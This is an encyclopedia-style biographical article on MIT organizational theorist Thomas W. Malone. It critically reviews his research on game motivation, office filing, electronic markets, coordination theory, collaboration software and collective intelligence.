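# Thomas W. Malone: Career, Research and Public Positions

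## Training at Stanford and research at Xerox PARC, to 1983

Thomas W. Malone (born 1952) is an American organizational theorist at the MIT Sloan School of Management who studies how people and computers can work together. He earned a doctorate in psychology at Stanford in 1980, worked as a research scientist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and joined MIT in 1983. There he wrote about electronic markets (1987) and the theory of coordination (1994), and brought together two decades of research in *The Future of Work* (2004). He founded the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence in 2006 and published the book *Superminds* in 2018. The terms "coordination" and "collective intelligence" recur throughout his work. Malone and Kevin Crowston defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities. Collective intelligence is groups of individuals acting together in ways that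 seem intelligent.

### Education

Malone earned a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics at Rice University, then a master's in engineering-economic systems and a PhD in cognitive and social psychology at Stanford. The earliest publication listed on his MIT Center for Collective Intelligence page is a 1975 article on computer simulation of interactions between two people, which appeared five years before he received his doctorate.

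His doctoral advisor was Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who had become a leading figure in computer-assisted instruction, in which a computer sets exercises and marks the answers. Malone wrote several papers with Suppes and others on how to run such teaching well. One, from 1979, was about predicting students' progress through a computer curriculum. Another was about how to divide limited computer time among students. A 1978 conference paper covered both that problem and how to motivate students at the computer, and motivation became the subject of his thesis.

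### Why computer games are fun

PARC was Xerox's research laboratory in Palo Alto, California, close to Stanford. Its engineers built the first distributed personal computing system between 1972 and 1980, according to Thacker in *Personal Distributed Computing*. An Ethernet local network connected the system's workstations, called Altos, to one another and to shared servers. One aim was an electronic office, in which people would write, file, find and send everything by computer. Malone worked at PARC on educational software and on information systems for offices. PARC and a National Science Foundation fellowship helped pay for his thesis research, and PARC issued the thesis as a technical report in August 1980.

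The thesis was about intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake rather than for a grade or a prize. Computer games were a convenient case because children chose to play them. If Malone could find out which features held the children's attention, designers might build them into lessons.

Malone began by asking grade-school children with up to two years' experience of computer games which ones they preferred. He reports this survey in *What Makes Things Fun to Learn* (1980), a short conference paper that drew design rules from his thesis. Forster (2008) gives the sample as 65 elementary students in *Making Learning Fun, A Taxonomy of Intrinsic Motivations for Learning*, a set of reading notes on Malone's later work. Malone then looked for features that the preferred games had in common, and found that having a goal correlated most strongly with preference.

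A commercial game with a clear goal may also keep score, make noises and move fast, so it is hard to tell from a survey correlation which of these the children were responding to. Malone therefore also ran experiments in which he varied the parts of a single game, Darts, which teaches fractions. Three balloons appear at random places on a number line, and the player guesses the position of one by typing a mixed number (a whole number with a fraction). An arrow then flies to that position and pops the balloon if the guess is right. Otherwise the arrow stays where it landed and the player shoots again. Circus music opens the game, and a short song rewards players who pop all three balloons in four tries or fewer.

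Malone made eight versions of Darts to compare the game with and without particular features. If children lost interest when he removed the balloons and arrows but kept the fractions, then the balloons and arrows had been part of the game's appeal. In the conference paper, he singled out the finding that boys seemed to like the fantasy of arrows popping balloons, while girls seemed to dislike it.

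From this work, and from earlier psychology, Malone built a framework with three headings: challenge, fantasy and curiosity.

Malone used "challenge" to mean a goal that the player is not certain to reach. A game bores people if they are sure to win or sure to lose, and he listed four ways to keep the outcome uncertain for players of different ability. The difficulty can vary, set by the program, the player or an opponent's skill. The game can have goals at more than one level, so that someone who can already pop every balloon still tries to do it in fewer shots. It can also reveal hidden information gradually, or include chance. Malone thought that challenge works by engaging players' self-esteem, so although they need clear feedback on how they are doing, feedback that is too clear about failure may drive them away.

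In his discussion of fantasy, Malone distinguished two ways of attaching a story to a lesson. In an extrinsic fantasy, the story depends on the skill being taught, but the skill does not depend on the story. In Hangman, for example, a wrong letter adds a limb to the hanged man, but the same drawing could be used to teach arithmetic. In an intrinsic fantasy, the skill also depends on the story. Darts presents fractions as the positions of balloons, and a wrong answer shows the player how far off it was and in which direction. Malone claimed that intrinsic fantasies are in general both more interesting and more instructive, because players can apply what they already know about the fantasy world to the unfamiliar material. A child who knows what it means for one object to be higher than another can use that knowledge to compare two fractions. He also noticed that in games like Hangman, the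 catastrophe can be so entertaining that players give wrong answers to see it.

Malone's third heading was curiosity, which he divided into a sensory kind, which light and sound can arouse, and a cognitive kind. His account of cognitive curiosity is the most speculative part of the framework. He proposed that people want their knowledge to be complete, consistent and economical, much as scientists want their theories to be, and that a good game shows players that their knowledge falls short of this. A player who believes that a larger denominator makes a larger fraction will see an arrow land lower than expected. The surprise arouses curiosity, and the arrow's position helps to correct the mistake.

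Malone applied these principles to an existing drill-and-practice arithmetic program. The program made the exercises harder as a student improved, and at the end of each lesson it printed the percentage of correct answers. He pointed out that these two features worked against each other. A perfect score was the only visible goal, and because students could not see the difficulty rising, that goal would seem to move further away as they approached it. As a simple remedy, he proposed letting students pick a fantasy, such as a rocket passing the planets on its way to Earth, keeping it on the screen throughout the lesson, and marking each move to a harder level with some fanfare.

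### How far the evidence reached

A sample of sixty-five children is enough to suggest that goals matter, but too small to rank a long list of features with any confidence. The children were also unusual, because few pupils in 1980 had spent months or years with computer games. Malone was still writing about microcomputers in homes and classrooms as a coming development. The Darts experiment had the better design, since it changed the game and kept everything else the same, but it tested only one game about one topic. It also compared eight versions, and boys and girls within them, so each comparison rests on only part of the sample.

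The clearest result from Darts was that the fantasy pleased the boys and put off the girls. This counts against any simple rule about fantasy, such as reading the framework as advice to add one. Malone sensibly concluded that designers should offer several fantasies and let players choose, and he warned that such preferences may depend on many things besides sex.

Much of the rest did not come from the experiments. The idea that environments should be neither too simple nor too complex came from the psychologists Daniel Berlyne and Jean Piaget, and the account of cognitive curiosity was Malone's own theory. He was open about this in the conference paper, where he begins by offering "my intuitions about what makes computer games fun" and describes his rules as a way to spark designers' creativity. The framework had enough support to serve as a checklist of things to try, but establishing general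 laws about what makes learning enjoyable would have required studying many more games and children.

Malone extended the framework with Mark Lepper, a psychologist who had co-edited a book on how rewards can undermine people's interest in a task. In two chapters published in 1987, they expanded it into a taxonomy of intrinsic motivations for learning and added control to the original three headings. *Intrinsic Fantasy* (Habgood, Ainsworth and Benford, 2005) summarizes control as depending on how many choices a game offers, how far the outcome follows from what the player does, and how powerful the effects of the player's actions are. The player's sense of control matters more than the control itself. Malone and Lepper also added motives that involve other people, which Forster lists as cooperation, competition and recognition. Including competition among these motives was a change from 1980,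 when Malone had suggested that an important reason people enjoy it is simply that an opponent provides a challenge of about the right difficulty.

The claim about intrinsic fantasy has held up less well than the headings. Habgood and colleagues ran an after-school club at an English primary school, where 40 children aged 7 to 11 learned to make computer games. The researchers showed them two example games that taught the same facts about computer parts. In one, a robot could not remember a door code until the player found its memory. In the other, a skateboarder answered multiple-choice questions. The children then designed games on topics of their choice. Of 34 designs, nine followed the quiz pattern and only one had an intrinsic fantasy. Fifteen taught nothing that their makers could identify, and the remaining nine were based on misconceptions, such as the idea that steering a character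 with the cursor keys would teach someone to swim.

These counts show that children find intrinsic games hard to invent, and many of the children could not see why such a game was educational. But the counts do not show that children learn less from playing one, so they do not refute Malone. Habgood and colleagues raised a more damaging conceptual objection, using the example of darts, in which players subtract their way from a starting score to zero. If players fired elephants from a cannon instead, but the rules and scoring stayed the same, the arithmetic would not change. The rules, rather than the fantasy, therefore tie the game to the arithmetic.

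They used a different example, but their objection also applies to Malone's Darts. If birds replaced the balloons on the number line, a child would learn the same thing about fractions. The lesson depends on the link between a number's size and its position on the line, which is part of the game's rules. Malone's explanation of why Darts teaches can still hold, because any visible objects will let a player draw on a sense of higher and lower. But his term "intrinsic fantasy" probably can't be defended, and Habgood and colleagues recommended dropping it altogether.

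### Files, piles and reminders

Malone's other research at PARC was about offices. Designers there wanted to model the computer screen on a desk, which raised the question of how people used real desks. He presented a study of this at a conference in Philadelphia in June 1982 and published it the following year as "How Do People Organize Their Desks?"

Malone interviewed a small number of office workers in their own offices and asked them to explain where they kept their papers and why. He found two basic units of organization, files and piles. The items in a file have titles and are usually in some order, such as alphabetical, whereas a pile needs neither titles nor any particular order. Malone saw reasons for keeping piles. Deciding how to categorize a document takes mental effort, and a pile lets the owner postpone that decision. A paper on top of the desk, unlike one in a cabinet, also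 reminds its owner that there is something to do.

This second finding mattered for design because a designer who concentrates on helping people find documents may produce a system that stores everything out of sight, leaving users without their reminders.

A few interviews cannot establish how common piles are, or whether people who make them work better or worse. But Malone's main observation has held up for files on personal computers, which he did not study. In the 1990s, researchers found that both DOS and Macintosh users avoided elaborate filing schemes. Both groups preferred to find a document by going to where they had left it, because seeing it there reminded them of what they had to do. *From User Needs to Opportunities in Personal Information Management* (2014), a study of how people organize paper and digital documents, describes Malone as a pioneer of research on how people organize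 information in their offices.

### From computers to organizations

In August 1982 Malone wrote a PARC working paper titled "Organizing Information Processing Systems: Parallels Between Human Organizations and Computer Systems." The comparison was a natural one to make in a laboratory full of networked computers. A company and a computer network both have to split large jobs into smaller ones, decide who or what will do each, and pass information between them. If these problems are alike, a solution that works in companies may be worth trying in networks, and vice versa.

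On a network of personal workstations, some machines sit idle while others have more work than they can handle. Malone, Fikes and Howard (1983) described *Enterprise*, a program that moved tasks between machines without a central controller. A machine with a task to assign requested bids from the others. They replied with estimates of when they could finish, based on their speed and the files they had already loaded, and the first machine gave the task to the best bidder. The bids were in time rather than money, so the market had no prices, and the paper's subtitle accordingly calls the scheduler "market-like."

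The three researchers built a prototype and used simulations to compare several methods of assigning tasks under different network arrangements and loads. In the extract from the paper in Blackwell's listing for *Enterprise a Market-Like Task Scheduler for Distributed Computing Environments*, they say the results apply to many forms of parallel computation, including processors that sit side by side and share memory.

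Both PARC and MIT, which Malone joined that year, issued the paper in October 1983. A central scheduler would have assigned the same tasks roughly as a manager does, by tracking every machine and giving each one its work. Companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to have their own employees do a job or buy it from an outside supplier. At MIT, Malone began to ask how cheaper computing would change that decision.

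## Coordination research, books and software companies at MIT, 1983–2005

Malone joined the MIT Sloan School of Management as an assistant professor in September 1983. According to his CV (Malone, 2019), he became an associate professor in 1985 and was appointed to the Patrick J. McGovern chair in 1989. His best-known paper from these years is about how computers would change the boundary between companies and markets. *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986) is the short conference version, and the full paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 1987.

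### Make or buy

Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin called it a hierarchy when a company makes a part itself and managers decide who does the work, and a market when the company chooses among many competing sellers. They also counted buying from a single outside supplier as a hierarchy, even though the two firms are legally separate.

Markets tend to have lower production costs because an outside supplier can spread the cost of its factory and equipment over many customers. But they also tend to have higher coordination costs, because a buyer has to find and compare suppliers, negotiate, and guard against being taken advantage of.

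Two properties of a product make these coordination costs especially high. One is asset specificity, which is high when a supplier must invest in something that only one buyer can use. A mould for the dashboard of one car model is worth little to any other carmaker, so once the supplier has paid for it, the buyer can press for a lower price. The other is the complexity of the product's description, or how much information a buyer needs to choose. A few words are enough to identify a company's shares, while the description of a business insurance policy may run to many pages.

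The three researchers expected technology to weaken both obstacles. Flexible manufacturing would make it cheaper to customize products, and electronic links would make it cheaper to exchange complicated descriptions. Their main argument was that coordination consists largely of communicating and processing information, so computers should make it cheaper everywhere. Markets should gain more than hierarchies because coordination costs more in markets.

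Suppose, for example, that making a part in-house costs 100 to produce and 5 to coordinate, 105 in total. Buying it costs 85 to produce and 25 to coordinate, 110 in total, so the company makes its own. If computers halve all the coordination costs, the in-house part costs 102.5 and the purchased part 97.5, so the company should buy. Buying saves 15 on production in both cases but at first adds 20 in coordination, so it becomes cheaper once coordination costs fall by more than a quarter.

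In this example, the result would be the same even if computers made internal coordination free, because the in-house part would still cost 100. A weaker point in the argument is its assumption that production costs stay fixed.

In *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects* (1986), Malone mathematically defined several kinds of market and hierarchy and derived the tradeoffs among them. He added vulnerability as a third cost, alongside production and coordination. He described the model as highly simplified.

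The evidence in the 1986 paper consisted mostly of cases. In the most striking one, computerized reservation systems let travel agents compare flights, and the share of airline bookings made through agents, rather than through the airlines' own sales departments, doubled from 35% to 70%. This fits the theory, but the United States also deregulated its airlines in 1978, which gave travellers more fares and routes to choose from and so another reason to use an agent.

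Malone and colleagues used the same industry to predict how electronic markets would develop. United Airlines first offered travel agents a system that could book only United flights. American Airlines responded with one that included every airline but listed American's flights first, and United soon did the same. Other airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal regulator, forced both companies to drop the biased listings, although both still earned fees from running the systems. The three researchers thought that competition and law would push other industries the same way, at least for standard products that are easy to describe. They expected personalized markets to come next, in which a buyer's automated agent would search the offers by the buyer's preferences, such as price, arrival time or an aisle seat.

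### Smaller firms and larger platforms

If computers shift work from hierarchies to markets, companies should buy more of what they once made and become smaller. Malone tested this with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, his former doctoral student, and with Vijay Gurbaxani and Ajit Kambil. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994) compared investment in information technology across US industries with four measures of firm size, including employees per firm and sales per firm. Average firm size fell significantly after industries invested more, and the fall was largest two to three years after the investment.

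The delay makes it less likely that shrinking firms caused the investment. But both could still have had a common cause, such as foreign competition. Industry averages also fall when many small firms open, even if no existing firm shrinks. And a smaller firm has not necessarily moved to a market. If a carmaker closes its seat factory and signs a long contract with a single seat supplier, its payroll falls, but the arrangement is still a hierarchy by the 1987 paper's definition.

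Eric Clemons and his co-authors argued in 1993 that technology would lead companies to buy more from outside, but from a few suppliers with whom they had lasting relationships. They called this the "move to the middle." *Twenty Years of Electronic Markets Research* (Alt and Klein, 2011) explains why a buyer might not want many suppliers competing for every order. Quality, trust and innovation are hard to write into a contract. A supplier has to invest in the relationship to provide them, and it has little reason to do so if it may lose the next order to a slightly cheaper rival.

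This objection limits the 1987 argument but does not overturn it, because Malone and his colleagues had expected electronic hierarchies to remain useful for customized products with complex descriptions. The two sides disagree about how much of the economy consists of such products. The firm-size test cannot settle this, because both theories predict smaller firms.

The later growth of very large companies is harder to reconcile with the prediction. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) used census data to study about 5,000 US firms. Firms that invested more in information technology had higher sales, and market concentration rose, but the effects on employment were smaller and less clear. Further statistical tests suggested that the technology helped cause these changes. In retailing, according to ProMarket, the average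 market share of an industry's top four firms rose from 30% in the 1990s to above 40% in the 2010s.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain this through production costs. Software lets a company copy the routines of its most efficient site to all its others. In the invented example, if this lowers the cost of producing the part in-house from 100 to 94 and coordination costs are halved, making the part costs 96.5 and buying it costs 97.5, so the company goes back to making its own. The 1994 study had found that sales per firm fell. The two studies cover different periods, and one uses industry averages while the other follows individual firms. Both may therefore be right about their own data, but the 1994 result is not a rule that holds in every period.

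Platforms such as Amazon and eBay support one part of the 1987 argument and count against another. They bring together vast numbers of independent buyers and sellers, as Malone and his colleagues expected, and the three had advised companies to earn money by running such markets. But a few of the operators became some of the largest companies in the world. Bias in the listings has also lasted longer than the airline case suggested, since Amazon sells its own products beside those of its rivals and charges sellers for prominent placement.

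In a 2011 interview with Rolf Wigand, Malone said that he and his co-authors had been trying "to predict broad, historical trends." Alt and Klein, who quote this, agreed that the paper had done so. The credit is fair, because the paper anticipated electronic buying and selling years before the commercial internet. The Economist's *Why collaborative thinking beats individual smarts* (2018) goes too far in finding evidence everywhere for the overall shift from hierarchies to markets. Firm sizes, market shares and the success of online shopping are indirect evidence, because none of them measures the proportion of economic activity that markets coordinate.

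### A theory of coordination

The 1987 paper treated coordination mainly as a cost. Malone also wanted to know what people do when they coordinate. In 1989 he became director of MIT's new Center for Coordination Science, which he led until 2006. There he developed coordination theory with Kevin Crowston, a doctoral student who completed his thesis in 1991. Their main paper on the theory, "The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination," appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 1994.

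Malone and Crowston defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities, which let them sort coordination problems by the kind of dependency. Activities may share a limited resource, such as a machine or a budget. One activity may produce something that another uses. Some activities have to happen at the same time, as in a meeting, and others are subtasks of a larger goal.

If a workshop makes brackets for an assembly line, for example, the brackets have to be ready before assembly starts, reach the line, and fit. There are several ways to meet each requirement. The workshop can keep a stock of brackets or deliver each batch just in time. To make sure the brackets fit, it can follow a standard design, or its engineers can talk to the assemblers.

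This approach is useful because a solution from one field may work in another. A group can allocate a shared resource, such as a conference room or a computer's processor, by first come, first served, by a manager's decision or by bidding. The Enterprise scheduler that Malone had worked on at PARC used bidding. But the theory only lists options. It does not predict which will work best in a particular company or how much each will cost, so it is closer to a classification than to a theory like the one in the 1987 paper.

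### Sorting mail

Malone's group also built software to help people coordinate. Its first major system, the Information Lens, dates from the mid-1980s, when some office workers were already getting more email than they wanted. The system offered templates for common kinds of message, such as a meeting announcement with separate fields for the date, time and place. Malone called these messages semi-structured because the computer could process the fields, while people could still write freely in the rest. Users wrote rules that sorted, selected or deleted their mail based on the contents of the fields. A sender could also address a message to "Anyone," and the system would pass it to people whose rules selected messages of that kind.

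Mackay, Malone and colleagues (1989), in *How Do Experienced Information Lens Users Use Rules?*, reported on an 18-month study at a company that was testing the system. They described 13 volunteers, each with at least three months' experience of the latest version. People without much computer experience were able to write useful rules. But many of these rules needed only the fields that every message has, such as the sender, the subject line or the mailing list, so mail filters could provide much of the benefit without Malone's templates. Because the volunteers had chosen to use the system, the study doesn't show how many of their colleagues would have written rules.

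Malone and Kum-Yew Lai extended the idea in Object Lens (1988), which they called a "spreadsheet" for cooperative work. A spreadsheet lets people who are not programmers build their own financial models, and Object Lens was meant to let them build their own tools for working together. Besides messages, it could hold structured records of people, tasks or products. Users could link these records, choose how to display them, and write rules to act on them automatically. Its successor, Oval, took its name from these parts: objects, views, agents and links. The developers used Oval to reproduce much of the functionality of several existing programs, including Lotus Notes and the Information Lens itself. This showed that a few building blocks could support many applications, but a researcher who knows the tool well can do more with it than a busy office worker can.

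Paul Resnick, another of Malone's doctoral students, took a different approach to filtering. He helped develop GroupLens (1994), which predicted how much readers would like articles on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. It used ratings from people with similar tastes instead of asking readers to write rules.

### The Process Handbook

From the early 1990s, Malone, Crowston and a large team built the Process Handbook, a database of business activities. They wanted it to help people redesign the way a company works by showing how other organizations carry out similar activities.

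The Handbook classifies each activity by its parts and by its types. The parts of selling a product, for example, include finding potential customers, informing them, taking orders, delivering the product and receiving payment. Its types include selling by mail order and selling in a shop. Each type has the same parts as the general activity unless an editor changes them. Malone's team borrowed this idea, called inheritance, from programming. Mail-order selling, for instance, keeps the step of informing customers but uses a catalogue to do it.

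A user can therefore move from an activity to its parts, to more specialized versions of it, or to a more general activity and from there to distantly related ones. Someone who wants to improve hiring might see it as a kind of buying and look at how purchasing departments find and compare suppliers.

The Handbook also records dependencies between activities, which the team reduced to three basic kinds: flow from one activity to another, sharing of a resource, and fit. In a fit dependency, several activities together produce one thing, as when separate groups of engineers design the engine and the body of the same car. Users can look up alternative ways to manage each kind.

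Malone and eleven co-authors described the project in *Management Science* in 1999 and reported one field study of its use. One study is enough to show that people can use the Handbook to generate ideas, but the team would have had to compare those ideas with a good consultant's, produced without the Handbook, to show that they were better. *Organizing Business Knowledge*, which Malone edited with Crowston and George Herman, collected the research in 2003. An earlier collection, *Coordination Theory and Collaboration Technology* (2001), which he edited with Gary Olson and John Smith, covered the wider field. Malone returned to classifying work activities in 2026, in research on AI.

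### Companies and patents

Some of this software led to patents. According to a 2018 biography from the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, Malone has 11 patents, although the center's list of them has 12 patent numbers, nine of them American. Four are for a user interface that he designed with Lai and others, five are for the Process Handbook, and three are for a method he developed with Chrysanthos Dellarocas for generating programs from descriptions of software systems.

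According to the same biography, Malone co-founded four software companies. An older biography from BBVA OpenMind, a publishing project of the Spanish bank BBVA, gives the number as three. The fourth may have come later, or the older biography may have left one out. Neither biography names the companies, and the employment history in Malone's CV does not include them.

Other companies worked on similar software. *Event-driven rule-based messaging system*, a Beyond Inc. patent by Gross, Digate and Lee, discusses Object Lens as earlier work. Malone is not one of the patent's inventors, and the discussion of his research is not evidence that he had a role in the company.

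### From scenarios to *The Future of Work*

From 1994 to 1999 Malone and Michael Scott Morton, a colleague at Sloan, directed an MIT initiative called Inventing the Organizations of the 21st Century. In January 1997 its members published two scenarios. In one, small firms and freelancers formed temporary networks for each project. In the other, people worked for enormous companies, or "virtual countries," that looked after many of their needs. The second scenario was a useful check on the 1987 prediction because it raised the possibility that cheap communication might go together with larger organizations.

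Malone's own writing mostly developed the first scenario. In "The Dawn of the E-Lance Economy" (1998), he and Robert Laubacher described freelancers who would find one another electronically, complete a project and disband. Such workers would lose the insurance, training and companionship that a job provides. Malone and Laubacher suggested that guilds could supply these, much as the Screen Actors Guild does for actors who move from film to film. The initiative's main papers appeared in *Inventing the Organizations of the 21st Century* (2003), which Malone edited with Laubacher and Scott Morton.

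*The Future of Work* (2004) brought these ideas together in an argument about the cost of communication. When communication is very expensive, people have to make decisions locally with whatever they know. As it becomes cheaper, they can send information to a central manager, who sees more than any of them and can make better decisions. When it becomes cheaper still, they can have the same information as the manager and make well-informed decisions themselves, which often makes them more motivated and inventive. Malone compared this to how societies went from small bands to kingdoms and then to democracies.

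The argument explains why the same trend could first help to create large corporations and later decentralize them. Its last step is weak because information that is cheap to send may still take a long time to understand, and some decisions need one person to settle a conflict, however well informed everyone is. Malone accepted part of this objection. In a 2004 interview with CIO Insight's *Web Extra*, he said that nearly every economy needs both centralized and decentralized decisions, and that markets need laws to constrain them.

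Malone described three ways to decentralize. In a loose hierarchy, managers delegate most decisions but still decide how to reward the results. In a democracy, people vote, and in a market, they make their own agreements. A company can also set up an internal market, as BP did when its business units traded permits to emit greenhouse gases.

He also hoped for what he called a marketplace for values, in which people would choose where to work, what to buy and where to invest according to whatever mattered most to them, not just money. He told CIO Insight that socially responsible investing already accounted for more than 10% of professionally managed funds in the United States. When the interviewer objected that business had become more concerned with profit over the previous 30 years, Malone agreed but thought the trend was reversing. But a freelancer can give up 10% of their income for free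 weekends only if they can afford to, so such a market would give more weight to the values of people with money.

On outsourcing, Malone expected wages around the world to become more equal over at least a generation. He acknowledged that people whose jobs moved abroad would suffer in the meantime, and wanted the United States to help them and to invest in education and innovation.

The book appeared in six other languages. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence lists favourable reviews in *USA Today*, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and elsewhere, though an author's own page is unlikely to list unfavourable ones. *The Economist* later credited the book with foreseeing "hyperspecialisation," the division of work into ever narrower tasks for different specialists. Online marketplaces for freelance work have grown much as Malone and Laubacher imagined. But most workers in rich countries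 still have an employer, and Malone had warned in 2004 that the changes would come far more slowly than enthusiasts had assumed during the internet boom.

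## The Center for Collective Intelligence and its studies of groups, 2006–2017

Malone launched the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence on October 13, 2006, the same year he stopped directing the Center for Coordination Science. At the new center he continued the older one's study of how people combine their work, and he also wanted to know when the combined result is intelligent. He thought the time was right because the internet let far more people work together than ever before.

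In his speech at the launch, which appeared online as *What is collective intelligence and what will we do about it?* (Malone, 2008), Malone gave several examples of collective intelligence. Google answered questions by drawing on web pages that millions of people had made for other purposes. Thousands of volunteers wrote Wikipedia. Companies posted research problems on InnoCentive, where outside scientists tried to solve them. Some firms ran prediction markets, in which people buy and sell forecasts of future events such as product sales. Malone thought many people were drawing the wrong lessons from such cases. Some believed doing anything collectively would improve it, while others took Wikipedia's flaws as proof that nothing works without central control.

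Malone gave the center the question of how to connect people and computers so that together they would act more intelligently than any person, group or computer ever had. The center is part of the Sloan School, but Malone (2012) said in *Collective Intelligence*, a conversation published by Edge, that it also includes faculty from the Media Lab, the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, and the Computer Science and AI Laboratory. According to the business magazine strategy+business, its advisory board included Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia and Alpheus Bingham of InnoCentive. Malone also sat on InnoCentive's strategic advisory board.

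Malone planned to collect cases, as business schools do, to build new examples, as engineers do, and to run experiments.

### A book by a crowd, and the "genome"

The center also had a part in *We Are Smarter Than Me* (2007), a book about how businesses can use communities. Its organizers invited more than a million students, graduates and staff of Sloan and the Wharton School, along with outside experts, to write it together on a wiki. By the time the book was ready, 4,375 people had registered and 250 had contributed to the wiki, or about one for every 4,000 invited. New Atlas' *Good Thinking* (2006), which reported on the center's launch, also reported Sloan's dean as saying that the center was leading a joint initiative, apparently this one. But Barry Libert and Jon Spector are the book's named authors, and Malone chaired the advisory board.

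In the center's project on the "genome" of collective intelligence, Malone, Robert Laubacher and Chrysanthos Dellarocas studied, among other things, why people take part in group efforts. By 2012 the center had collected more than 200 examples and found about 19 recurring design patterns, or "genes," which describe what a group does, who does it, why and how. Linux, a free operating system, combines the "crowd" gene, because anyone can write a new module, with the "hierarchy" gene, because Linus Torvalds and a few lieutenants decide which modules to include. Reasons for contributing also differ, as InnoCentive pays for the best solutions, whereas Wikipedia's contributors are unpaid.

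Such a list, much like the Process Handbook, can help a company think of arrangements it has not considered, but it cannot show which ones work. Malone usually gave successes as examples, and a failed project may have had the same genes as Linux. To find out which genes matter, the center would have had to collect failures as carefully as successes.

In April 2012 Malone co-organized the first academic conference on collective intelligence, whose speakers included economists, biologists and computer scientists. He edited the *Handbook of Collective Intelligence* (2015) with Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford. A journal followed in 2022. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence credits its faculty with a key role in creating the field, although Malone had acknowledged at the center's launch that researchers in psychology, organization theory and other disciplines had already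 done much of the groundwork.

### Measuring a group's intelligence

The center's best-known experiments used a method from the study of individual intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman documented that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers call the statistical factor behind this pattern "general intelligence." Malone worked with Anita Woolley of Carnegie Mellon University, Christopher Chabris of Union College, and Alex Pentland and Nada Hashmi of MIT to find out whether groups have a similar factor. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), published in *Science*, reported the results of testing 699 people in 192 groups.

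Forty of these groups had three members each and worked together for up to five hours. The researchers first measured each person's intelligence. Each group then did five tasks: thinking of uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgments, planning a shopping trip with limited resources, and typing out a difficult text. Finally, each group played checkers against a computer.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which finds the weighted average of the five scores that captures the most variation between groups. If the tasks had nothing in common, this average would capture about a fifth of the variation. But groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28. If every pair of tasks had that correlation, the first factor would explain (1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5, or 42%, of the variation. It actually explained 43%, and the next factor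 explained 18%. In a small sample, chance can also produce a factor somewhat above a fifth, but by the researchers' own test, the first factor needed to explain only about 28% to count as real. They called the first factor collective intelligence, or *c*.

An intelligence test is useful because it predicts other things, so the checkers game was an important test of *c*. Groups with a higher *c* did better at checkers, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlations with the members' average intelligence (0.18) and the most intelligent member's intelligence (0.13) were not statistically significant. With 40 groups, though, a correlation has to be about 0.3 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of members' intelligence.

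Another 152 groups, with two to five members each, gave a similar result. The first factor explained 44% of the variation and the second 20%. The final task was to design a building under a set of constraints. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence predicted the score, with a correlation of 0.33. In groups, the members' average intelligence did not significantly predict the score, but *c* did, with a correlation of 0.28. *c* therefore accounted for only about 8% of the differences between groups, compared with 27% in checkers.

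The factor was also much more closely related to some tasks than to others. Among the three-person groups, *c* correlated at 0.86 with the visual puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.42 with moral judgments and 0.38 with brainstorming. It is therefore a better guide to how well a group will do on a puzzle than to how many ideas it will have.

### Why some groups did better

Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. The table gives the correlations that Woolley and colleagues found for other features of the groups.

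| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Members' average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

They measured social sensitivity with a test called "Reading the Mind in the Eyes," in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person pictured is thinking or feeling. Some of the groups wore electronic badges that recorded who spoke and when. In these groups, *c* was lower when a few people did most of the talking.

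The finding about women received the most press attention. Malone told Edge that *c* rose more or less steadily with the share of women, up to all-female groups, so the benefit did not come from mixing the sexes. The researchers attributed the pattern to social sensitivity. Women in the sample scored higher than men on the eyes test, so a group with more women usually had a higher average score. Malone preferred the interpretation that this score is what matters, in which case a group of perceptive men should do just as well.

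A statistical test narrowly supported this account. The result was significant when the researchers tested for an effect in one direction only, but just missed the usual threshold when they tested for an effect in either direction. When they analyzed social sensitivity, speaking turns and the share of women together, all three had similar predictive power, but only social sensitivity was significant.

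The difference between social skill and intelligence as predictors of *c* is also smaller than the publicity suggested. Their correlations with *c* were 0.26 and 0.19, and neither explains more than 7% of the differences between groups. The results suggest that managers should pay attention to how a group talks, but they are not a good reason to choose its members for empathy instead of ability.

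### Groups that never meet

*Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014), which Malone co-wrote, tested whether being good at reading faces helps a group less when its members cannot see each other. The researchers assigned 272 people to 68 groups of four. In 32 groups the members sat around a small table and talked freely. In the other 36 they sat scattered around a large room, did not know who else was in their group, and communicated only by text chat. Both kinds of group spent about an hour on the same tasks, which included Sudoku, word puzzles and remembering details of a video.

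The first factor explained 49% of the variation between the face-to-face groups and 41% between the online ones. The eyes test predicted *c* about equally well in both, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.55. Engel and colleagues concluded that the test measures a broader ability to work out what other people are thinking, which also helps in interpreting typed messages.

Another possibility is that the test partly measures verbal ability. People have to know what the answer words mean, and a good vocabulary would also help in text chat and word puzzles. The study did not report how members' intelligence was related to *c*, so it cannot separate these explanations.

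### One factor, or several?

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed six samples from four studies, including the original data, in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017). They argued that the results did not support a general factor that explains much of a group's performance across many kinds of task. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé said that group performance depends on too many things, including leadership, communication and decision-making skills, for one factor to predict it. Woolley, Kim and Malone defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

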